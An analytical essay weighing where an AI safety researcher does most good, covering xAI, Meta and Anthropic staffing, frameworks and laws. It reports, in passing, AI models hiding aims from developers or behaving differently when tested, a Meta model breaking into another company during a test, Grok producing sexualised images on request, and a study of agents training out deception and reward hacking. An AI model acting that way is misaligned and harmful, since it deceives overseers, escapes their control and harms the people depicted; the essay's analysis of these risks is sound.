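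### Does a lone researcher give the company cover?

Some critics think a powerless safety researcher can do harm just by being there. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to the public. He expects safety researchers to fall ever further behind the engineers who make models larger and connect them to more of the outside world. Some safety techniques also make models more useful and so easier to sell. If competition gets fiercer, managers can order a safety researcher to work on products or lose her job. Remmelt would rather companies left nearly ceremonial posts empty and told the public openly that they were being reckless.

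Remmelt was writing about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. How much cover a researcher provides depends on the company and on who already works there, as does the value of her research. If xAI had nobody working on severe risks, its first recruit would let it claim to have a safety team. A fourth would add little to that claim, and even the first would add nothing if the company would otherwise have hired someone else. Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it far more in recruiting and lobbying, but adding one person to a staff of more than a hundred hardly changes that reputation.

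The harm could still outweigh a small benefit. In the first section's example, the researcher's implementation work at xAI was worth 1.62 units when the company had a 30 per cent chance of using it, and 0.54 when the chance was 10 per cent. If the cover she gave the company did 1 unit of harm, she would do good on balance in the first case and harm in the second. The objection is therefore most serious for someone who would be the company's first or only safety researcher and whose work the company would probably ignore.

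Derek Shiller replied to Remmelt that it was far from obvious that safety research at big companies is ceremonial, and that even a ceremonial post might be worth taking for someone without other good options. A person inside can follow what the company is doing and use that knowledge later in her career. The people building the models might take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried. She can become a whistleblower if the company behaves recklessly, and even if she can't prevent a disaster, she can leave a record of the warnings it received. If the company's internal politics change, it would help to have people in place who have already thought about the problem.

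Remmelt sees whistleblowing as the deciding factor. He thinks safety researchers' presence could turn out to do more good than harm if some of them are prepared to expose bad practice, but he doesn't see when they would ever resist if they only talk to their colleagues. He also advises against waiting for clear signs of a threat to human survival, because by then it would be too late.

Waiting for the right moment is difficult for other reasons too. A company that fears leaks may show its most sensitive work only to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because the company can move her away from secret work even if the law prevents it from firing her. She also has to judge when the evidence will convince outsiders, who may not recognise a danger that seems obvious to her. So a junior researcher's chance of exposing something important is probably small, though at a company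 with two or three safety staff, nobody else may recognise it.

Access is the stronger part of Shiller's case because it doesn't depend on a dramatic disclosure and can help the researcher in a later job at a government institute or a nonprofit. But her access is easier to replace than he suggests if the company already employs people who share her worries, so it matters more at a thinly staffed company than at Anthropic.

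The same considerations also affect when to leave. In Shlegeris's experience, most people who quit an AI company they considered too careless left because they found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, but this advice doesn't apply to Anthropic.

A reader of *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that safety researchers who left AI companies had inside information about whether their work was having any effect, so their departure is some evidence that it wasn't. But people also leave because of poor performance reviews or a dislike of the culture, and concern about safety is a more flattering explanation. Hatfield-Dodds, in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, distinguishes leaving in protest from leaving to be more effective elsewhere. He thought only one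 or two people had quit a leading company in protest over its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a realistic option.

Another commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left, whatever their main reason for going. A resignation can therefore have some of the effect of whistleblowing, but a researcher can only resign once, and she loses her access when she does. If she was the only safety researcher at a careless company, nobody is left who would notice the next problem. She loses less by resigning if the company has already cut her off from its models and plans.

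## What has happened to safety staff at xAI and Meta?

xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which makes it the closest real case to the lone researcher in the earlier examples. The team seems to have helped get xAI to publish its tests, but warnings from safety staff didn't stop the company's most harmful release.

### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (also called a model card), the report in which a developer describes a new model's tests, limits and dangers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company had promised to be open about its models' abilities and its risk assessments, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The promise was voluntary, so no regulator could punish xAI for breaking it.

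Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized the omission. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, made a similar complaint. Marks accepted that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings.

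Dan Hendrycks, who has advised xAI since 2023 for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), disputed part of this. Nolan reported that he denied xAI had done no safety testing. His post on X was narrower, and denied only that xAI had done no "dangerous capability evals". TechCrunch also reported it in this form. Such tests measure whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a weapon, but not whether it would refuse to help or whether it deceives its users. Hendrycks answered the charge that xAI had tested nothing, but he gave no results, so he did not answer the complaint that it had published nothing.

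xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. It covers how easily people can misuse the model, tendencies such as deception, and abilities that could help an attacker. This makes Hendrycks's statement more believable, but a card written afterwards can't prove that the tests came first. For its next model, xAI was clearer about the order. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, the company states that it tested this coding model before release. It checked for misuse and bad tendencies on the final version and for dangerous abilities on a nearly final one.

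The safety team probably deserves some of the credit. Norman Mu, who led it, wrote in his farewell post on X that its milestones included xAI's first official risk framework, first model cards and first rounds of safety training. He had a reason to present the team's work well, but few others at xAI had the job of running the tests and writing the cards. The public criticism probably helped too. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months, but the update took about six. xAI released it and the model cards only after outsiders had criticized the company for not having them.

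*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI itself considered Grok 4 strong in biology and chemistry, so its safeguards against misuse mattered a good deal. But the essay argues that misuse through a company's own service is a fairly small problem, because attackers can use freely downloadable models instead, and companies can withdraw a model once the misuse becomes serious. On this view, the team spent much of its limited time on the less important danger.

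### The warnings about sexual images

The safety teams at X who warned managers about sexual images had much less success. xAI originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that they wouldn't teach the model to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this rule, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of requests to "undress" somebody.

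In December xAI built Grok's image editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

xAI released the tools despite early, specific warnings that proved correct. It imposed limits only after a public outcry, while regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. It promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing only where such images were illegal, and the *Washington Post* found that American users of the Grok app could still make them.

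Commercial pressure didn't help the safety teams either. Average daily downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of January were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of December. The equilibrium argument in the section on replaceability depends on companies having a commercial reason to buy safeguards. Grok grew rapidly while a safeguard was missing, so a researcher who had got one installed in November would have done something the company was unlikely to pay for on its own.

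This account is fairly solid because it draws on more than half a dozen former employees and people familiar with Musk's thinking, as well as internal documents. But it can't show how often warnings worked. If somebody at xAI had persuaded a manager to drop a dangerous feature, neither would have had much reason to tell a reporter.

### "Safety is a dead org"

In early December 2025, just before the wave of images, three senior xAI staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. In February 2026 two co-founders, including Jimmy Ba, the head of AI safety, left within two days of each other. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counted at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks.

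Field (2026) interviewed two former employees for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* One said that xAI had let its safety team go and had almost no safety review left, apart from basic filters such as those for child abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. By his account, staff made many decisions about what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Musk had just shared a new organisation chart that didn't mention a safety team. Its four areas were the main Grok model and its voice version, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate whole companies in software.

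Both men spoke anonymously, the first because he feared retaliation. Both were disappointed with xAI's products, which may have affected how they saw everything else, and neither could report on what happened after he left. The chart is weak evidence by itself, because a team of three could easily belong to one of the four areas. But the named departures and the *Washington Post*'s separate reporting fit the two men's account.

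A third former employee, Devin Kim, has given his name. He joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership post. In June 2026 he sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Kim isn't a neutral witness, because he is seeking damages and has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

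Kim's account seems to conflict with that of the second anonymous employee, who blamed Musk. Both could be right if Musk wanted tests for weapons and other severe dangers but disliked limits on what Grok could say or draw. If Kim is right, a safety researcher needs the support of her manager as well as the head of the company, because her manager can cancel her work or dismiss her before the head of the company hears about it. Somebody considering an offer from xAI would learn more by asking who her manager would be than by reading Musk's warnings about AI.

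### Musk's case against separate safety teams

Musk responded to the reports by saying safety is everyone's job. He said the restructuring was meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

There is a reasonable argument for his position. The engineer who builds a feature usually knows best how it can fail, and she can fix it without waiting for another department to persuade her. A separate team may have no power and exist mainly to reassure outsiders, which is close to Remmelt's complaint about safety researchers in general. Anthropic and OpenAI also give safety work to the teams that build their models, but they still employ many people whose main job is safety.

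If 500 engineers each spent 1 per cent of their time on safety, together they would do as much work as five full-time staff, which is more than xAI's safety team had in 2025. But each would have only 24 minutes in a 40-hour week, enough to follow a checklist and far too little to design a test for deception. Some of the most important tests also aren't tied to any one feature. For example, an engineer who builds image tools doesn't need to find out whether Grok behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

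Musk's other companies are a doubtful template for xAI. Rocket engineers can test a valve until it breaks, and the valve can't detect the test and change its behaviour. In its December framework, xAI (2025) itself wrote that AI presents unique difficulties compared with fields such as aerospace engineering, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a model. It also warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

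The framework also departs from the idea that safety is everyone's job by making named "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, carrying out audits and watching for serious incidents. If these people have time for the work and can delay a release, xAI has something like a safety team, but the title will make little difference if they are engineers with a release to finish.

### What xAI has published since

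xAI dated that framework 30 December 2025, about four weeks after the senior staff announced their departures. It contains two numerical conditions for releasing a model. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when somebody pressures it to lie, it must be dishonest less than half the time. xAI says it plans to add more thresholds.

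Neither condition is strict. If Grok answered a forbidden question 5 per cent of the time, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 14 wordings would have a 51 per cent chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI could block the user before the fourteenth. But the limit is also an average across questions, so Grok could answer one dangerous question every time and still pass. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the MASK cases would meet the honesty condition.

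The framework does show how outside work can reach a company with hardly any safety staff. Several outside bodies, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND, helped xAI identify which steps in making a biological or chemical weapon its filters should block. Hendrycks was an author of both MASK and WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that xAI also uses. xAI might have adopted these tests without him, since anyone can use them. Still, they are examples of exportable research, and Hendrycks, as an adviser paid $1 a year, may have had as much effect on what xAI measures as a full-time employee would have.

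xAI also kept publishing test results after former employees had said safety was dead there. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers misuse, loss of control, and abilities related to weapons, hacking and manipulation. xAI ran most of these tests on a single agent, although customers can also run the model as several agents working together. This is a serious gap if agents do things in groups that they don't do alone. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is partly a product description, with chapters on office work, research and search before the one on hacking abilities and safeguards.

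In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, xAI promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Customers will like this, but it prevents safety staff from quietly passing a suspicious request to a weaker model. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that when xAI released Grok 4.7 in September, the company claimed that the model had new safeguards and had set records on two tests of blocking malicious requests, one for biology and one for hacking. A model could do very well on both tests and still have aims it hides from its developers.

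"Zero safety whatsoever" is therefore not a fair description of xAI in late 2026, if it ever was. It is less clear whether new specialists, ordinary engineers or contractors ran the tests. xAI may have hired specialists, since it advertised safety posts after the image scandal, but at least one of those posts involved building software to find abuse, spam and threats to children, which has little to do with loss of control.

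The company is also changing so fast that any description of it will soon be out of date. In June it put an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service in charge of the human data team, as Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. His predecessor had been at xAI for a year and a half. A researcher who joins because she trusts a particular manager may soon report to someone else.

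### Meta's delayed model

Meta went through a reorganisation similar to xAI's. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to groups working on generative AI products and infrastructure, saying they would continue to work on responsible development. When it set up its superintelligence unit in 2025, it again had a small specialist group. By early 2026 the unit's director of alignment was Summer Yue, who had worked for Alexandr Wang at his previous company, Scale AI. If Wang trusts her judgement, the group could have more influence than its size suggests, but it would lose that extra influence if either of them left.

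Meta has also published rules for its most advanced models. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, it promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as a devastating cyberattack, if it couldn't reduce the risk. Meta wrote these rules itself and decides when they apply. Its April 2026 account of how it tests its models gives outsiders something to check, but Meta wrote that too, and it wants to release the models.

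Meta's most important safety decision so far was to delay a Muse model for months. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the reason was concern about safety and security. In August, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. The order of events doesn't prove that the break-in caused the delay or that safety staff used it to argue for one, though both are plausible.

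It is also unclear from Zuckerberg's mention of security which staff influenced the decision. Meta's computer security staff may have asked for more time, without input from alignment researchers, because the model could escape from its test environment. Or Zuckerberg and Wang may have decided for themselves once they saw how much such an accident could harm the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, reports of the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra linked it directly to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

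Even if safety staff deserve only a modest share of the credit for the delay, they may have averted a lot of harm. Suppose the delay averted 100 units of harm, and Meta's leaders would have had a 70 per cent chance of ordering it without any safety staff. If a group of five raised that chance to 90 per cent, the group averted 20 units of expected harm, or 4 per member. That is twice what a researcher achieved in a year of working alone in the earlier example. If the leaders would certainly have ordered the delay anyway, the five contributed nothing to the decision, although they may have made better use of the extra months. Meta could make the staff's contribution much clearer by publishing what they found, who recommended the delay and what the company changed before the launch.

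### Legal duties as a source of authority

Legal requirements can sometimes help a researcher who has little support from her managers. Without them, a busy manager can refuse her request for two more weeks to finish a test. If the law requires the company to publish the result when it releases the model, the manager needs her work, and the company's lawyers have a reason to take her side.

California has had such a law since 1 January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may not punish staff who manage those risks for reporting a serious danger, and they must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Kim lost his job about four months before these protections took effect,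 so his lawsuit must rely on older California law.

xAI's behaviour suggests that the duty matters. It missed its own deadline for updating its draft framework, and it released Grok 4 without the openness it had promised in Seoul. But it published the December framework two days before the California law took effect, although several of its senior safety staff were leaving, and it stated in the document that the framework complied with the law. The legal deadline probably did more to bring this about than the remaining staff could have done by asking.

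The law lets companies choose their own thresholds, so the person who drafts a framework is unusually important. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 was a voluntary promise in its earlier framework, which Mu listed among his team's milestones. Since January, the law has required xAI to follow the framework that contains the limit, so a few people's work became legally binding after their leader had announced his departure. xAI can still weaken the limit, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

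The law covers only some dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes by an AI system, or loss of control. The safety teams that warned about Grok's images could not have relied on the law. It also might not have required Meta to report a break-in during a test if nobody was hurt.

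The table compares the main outside rules and promises.

| Rule or promise | Does it bind xAI and Meta? | What safety staff can use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Yes | Published framework and test summaries; protection from retaliation | Companies set the thresholds; fines of at most $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful general models offered in the EU | Duties to test models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Broad wording leaves room to argue over how much testing is enough |
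| EU code of practice | Voluntary; xAI signed the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign | A promise to give those responsible for risks enough staff, information and computing power | A company can choose another way to comply with the Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Both signed, but no court can enforce it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty for ignoring it |

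A voluntary promise is of some use to a safety researcher. She can remind her managers of it, and a board committee gives her somebody above them to talk to. But she has to hope that they would be embarrassed to break it, and embarrassment did not stop xAI's managers from releasing Grok 4 without a report.

A legal duty makes a company more likely to use a safety researcher's work, but also more likely to hire somebody else if she declines the job, which reduces the difference she makes by taking it. In the first section's example, her implementation work at xAI was worth 6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.62 units. Suppose a new law raises the chance that xAI uses the work from 30 to 70 per cent, but also raises the share that others would have done anyway from 10 to 60 per cent. Her contribution is then 6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.68 units, almost the same as before. If others would have done only 30 per cent of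 the work, her contribution rises to 2.94 units. This lower share is more likely for work that goes well beyond the legal minimum, such as checking whether a model passed a required test only because it recognised the test.

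## What does one more researcher add at Anthropic?

In late 2026 Anthropic began moving many of its engineers into safety work, which is the best recent evidence of how much more safety work the company wants done. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that AI companies should slow down enough to build the technology safely, and described the steps Anthropic was taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had moved "indefinitely" to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pretraining (the first long stage of training), reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them.

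Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

### More work than people, or people to spare?

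The transfers suggest that Anthropic has more safety work than its safety staff can do. A company in a close race loses something valuable by moving more than a hundred people off the teams that build its models, so Anthropic's leaders must think those people will be more useful on safety. If so, an outside recruit would have plenty to do.

But the transfers also show that Anthropic can fill safety posts without hiring. A pretraining engineer already knows the company's code and can start next week. If "dozens" means about 40, the two transfers add 140 people to Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff, bringing the total to about 260. On the logarithmic curve, the next recruit would then add less than half as much as before the transfers.

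If she displaces someone who already works at Anthropic, the work he does instead also matters. Suppose she would produce 10 units of risk reduction, and the engineer Anthropic would otherwise transfer would produce 7. If she takes the post, he stays on the pretraining team and helps make the next model more capable. She adds 3 units of safety work, but if his pretraining work does 2 units of harm, the net gain is only 1 unit, and if it does 4, hiring her makes things slightly worse. She displaces no one if Anthropic has already decided how many people to transfer and would hire her as well. She could ask her future manager whether that is the case.

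How much another safety researcher would add also depends on the kind of work the transferred staff are doing. Mathur reported that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. An engineer from the inference team may be better at these jobs than a safety researcher, but is less likely to be good at working out whether a model hides its aims. Amodei did not say how many people moved to alignment and how many to security, so the transfers may have done little to fill the gap that another safety researcher would fill.

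They may not last either. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If Anthropic fell behind a competitor, reassigned engineers could return to their old teams, while a career alignment researcher would probably stay.

### Research that other companies use

The best argument for joining Anthropic is that her work could influence other companies too. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods, other companies adopt them, and responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match them. There is some sign that OpenAI is following Anthropic's lead, as Anthropic says it wants. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions that critics might call some of OpenAI's alignment work derivative of Anthropic's, and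 gives the two companies' frameworks for severe risks as one example.

Recruitment is part of the strategy. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Our researcher could therefore have a small effect on xAI by rejecting its offer and explaining why. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits. The effect also depends on how much a company wants the people who turn it down. xAI might change its publication policy to recruit an excellent engineer, but it has less reason to do so for a safety researcher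 if it barely has a safety team.

Anthropic can also give her access to models that outsiders never see. *The Checklist*, an older essay on the company's safety plans, says Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, including enough computing power. *The Checklist* therefore treats staying close to the frontier, within safety limits, as perhaps the top priority for the plan's first phase. This access helps her research, but the need for it also gives Anthropic a safety argument for building ever more capable models.

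A new rule gives safety staff a further small advantage. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The wait doesn't apply to safety, alignment or security work once the company has cleared the model for internal use, so her team could use it up to two weeks before the people building its successor.

She would also have experienced colleagues, although evidence from British universities suggests that the first dozen or two provide most of the benefit.

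### How far do Anthropic's leaders listen?

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the release, even though competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. This account comes from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

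This compares well with what happened to the warnings about Grok's images. But the alarm was false, and the people who raised it already worked at Anthropic. The episode shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept a short delay to check a warning, but not what they would do if a test confirmed the danger and the only remedy would take a year.

Anthropic's leaders and safety staff may also have a lasting disagreement about risk. A commenter in *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed that the leaders who think most about misalignment, including Amodei, consider the risk from misalignment about five times smaller than the commenter does, and the risk from totalitarian regimes about twice as large. The commenter thought the more opinionated members of the alignment science team had views closer to the commenter's own.

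If this guess is right, the leaders would reject many delays that their own alignment staff wanted. One way to judge a delay is to divide the misalignment risk it removes by the risk it adds from authoritarian states catching up. The leaders would put the first number at a fifth of the commenter's figure and the second at double, so their ratio would be a tenth of the commenter's. A newcomer who shared the alignment staff's views would mostly repeat what the leaders had already heard from people they know and trust, so she would need new evidence to make much difference.

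If she had such evidence, it could matter a lot. About 260 people now do safety work at Anthropic, so persuading the company to extend its delay by one week would add about 260 person-weeks of safety work before training begins, as much as she could do alone in five years.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains in unusual detail why he decided to join Anthropic. He is a philosopher and had worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team investigating the risks and potential of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and the document describing how it should behave, which he calls its constitution or spec.

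He thought this might be the best way for him to help. His background suited him to the work, and he wanted to see up close the kind of AI development he had written about from a distance. But one serious objection he raised to his own job was that most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their spec, and improving the spec would do little about those. He gave this some weight, but replied that a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying a flawed spec. He added that the content of the spec may affect how well a company can train a model to follow it, and that it also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

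Carlsmith also took seriously the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent. When so many safety researchers work for one company, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise it in public, and leave gaps elsewhere. The field also depends heavily on that company not going wrong. He had no general answer and said he was mostly "biting the bullet", because Anthropic was a notably better place for him to do the particular work he wanted.

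His case shows that a well-staffed company can have thinly staffed areas. According to Olson's column, one person wrote most of Claude's constitution. Somebody who joins that work may have only a few close colleagues, however many people at Anthropic test models or build safeguards. So the total of 119 or 260 is a poor guide to how much a particular newcomer would add.

Carlsmith had doubts about Anthropic besides crowding. He thought the company was probably good for the world, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future, and he didn't think any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thought Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic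 than some of its competitors. But he knew safety-minded people at institutions he considered much more likely to do harm, and he thought they were right to work there, so his argument doesn't rule out a job at xAI.

Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave even if his Anthropic shares lost value. A researcher with two offers could ask both companies for the same agreement before accepting either. She would learn something about e, other companies' use of her work, from their answers.

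### Resignations and commercial pressure

Some people have reached the opposite conclusion after working at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and posted his resignation letter on X. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other connected crises, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He didn't name a decision he objected to, so it is hard to tell how often that pressure changed what the company did.

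Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, thought Anthropic was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors by themselves. More safety staff would not have met Coxon's complaint, because he objected to the company's main activity.

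Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees, so 260 safety staff would be about 5 per cent. A newcomer would have far more colleagues who share her concerns than the first employees did, but those colleagues would be a much smaller part of the company.

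Anthropic's leaders acknowledge the commercial pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September before the delay was announced, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". In the second essay he wrote that setbacks in launching models had been costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. One day's rise doesn't show how shareholders would react to a delay that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

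The delay is also small compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped for six weeks in every 26 would make as much progress in the other 20 weeks as it used to make in 40. Safety work would have to speed up by about half to keep pace, and one more researcher increases a staff of 260 by less than half a per cent.

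It isn't clear who deserves the credit for the delay. Safety staff may have persuaded Amodei, or he may have decided for himself, and outside critics may also have played a part. Shortly before the announcement, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the critics made the difference, the delay is weak evidence for joining Anthropic and better evidence for pressuring it from outside.

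In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company looks good to people who believe care and competent management can solve the safety problem, but that the outlook is grim for everybody if the problem is much harder. If care and competent management are enough, another researcher contributes to an effort that could succeed. If they aren't, she may improve Claude without changing the outcome, unless she finds a new approach or strong evidence that the existing one is failing.

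Harsh criticism of Anthropic can be a reason to join it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. If they are right, and the reason is that its models are the most capable, then Anthropic is the riskier company in the earlier calculation about an accident anywhere, and it has the fivefold advantage. That advantage would disappear if others at Anthropic would have done more than four-fifths of her work anyway and nobody at xAI would have done any of it.

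### Is safety a shrinking part of Anthropic's research?

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a "very robust" fall in safety's share of Anthropic's publications. Lennart Finke, who did the analysis, collected 86 posts from Anthropic's website from 2021 to 2025, 59 from OpenAI's blog, and 233 papers from DeepMind. He gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then classed each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to the safety share over time. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

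The finding is weaker than it sounds because, as one reader pointed out, Finke's program missed a separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Including that site could change the yearly shares a great deal, since 86 posts over five years is an average of only 17 a year. If 8 of 17 posts were about safety, the share would be 47 per cent, and adding five missed safety posts would raise it to 59 per cent. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would add the site to a later version.

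He also warned that his method counts a short post the same as a major paper. The share could have fallen just because Anthropic writes more about popular products such as Claude Code, even if it does as much safety research as before. Another reader doubted that public data could answer the question, since companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. The data also end before the transfers of 2026. For the researcher, the number of good safety papers matters more than their share, because the share can fall even as a company publishes more of them every year, if its product announcements grow faster.

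### AI agents as safety researchers

A new researcher at Anthropic may also have to compete with Claude. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten kinds of failure out of other models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in what a model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

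For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small, freely available model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results, but they never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

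share of gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving only on the easy benchmarks. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

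For each of the ten failures, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark, which the agents had never been told about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. To compare the agents with people, the team paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Claude Opus 4.8 with a survey of the literature | 2.5 years in AI safety on average, and a paper on at least one of the failures |
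| Time | up to 48 hours for each of five agents | up to 8 hours per idea |
| Could they test and revise? | Yes; roughly 150 scored methods per failure | No |
| Cost per hour | about $4 each, plus hardware | $150 |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 before hardware, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work.

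Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and researchers at leading companies might have done better. The best of 150 scores is also partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it really was. The extra benchmark and the tests on larger models make it unlikely that the agents succeeded only by luck, but they don't show how humans would have done with 150 attempts.

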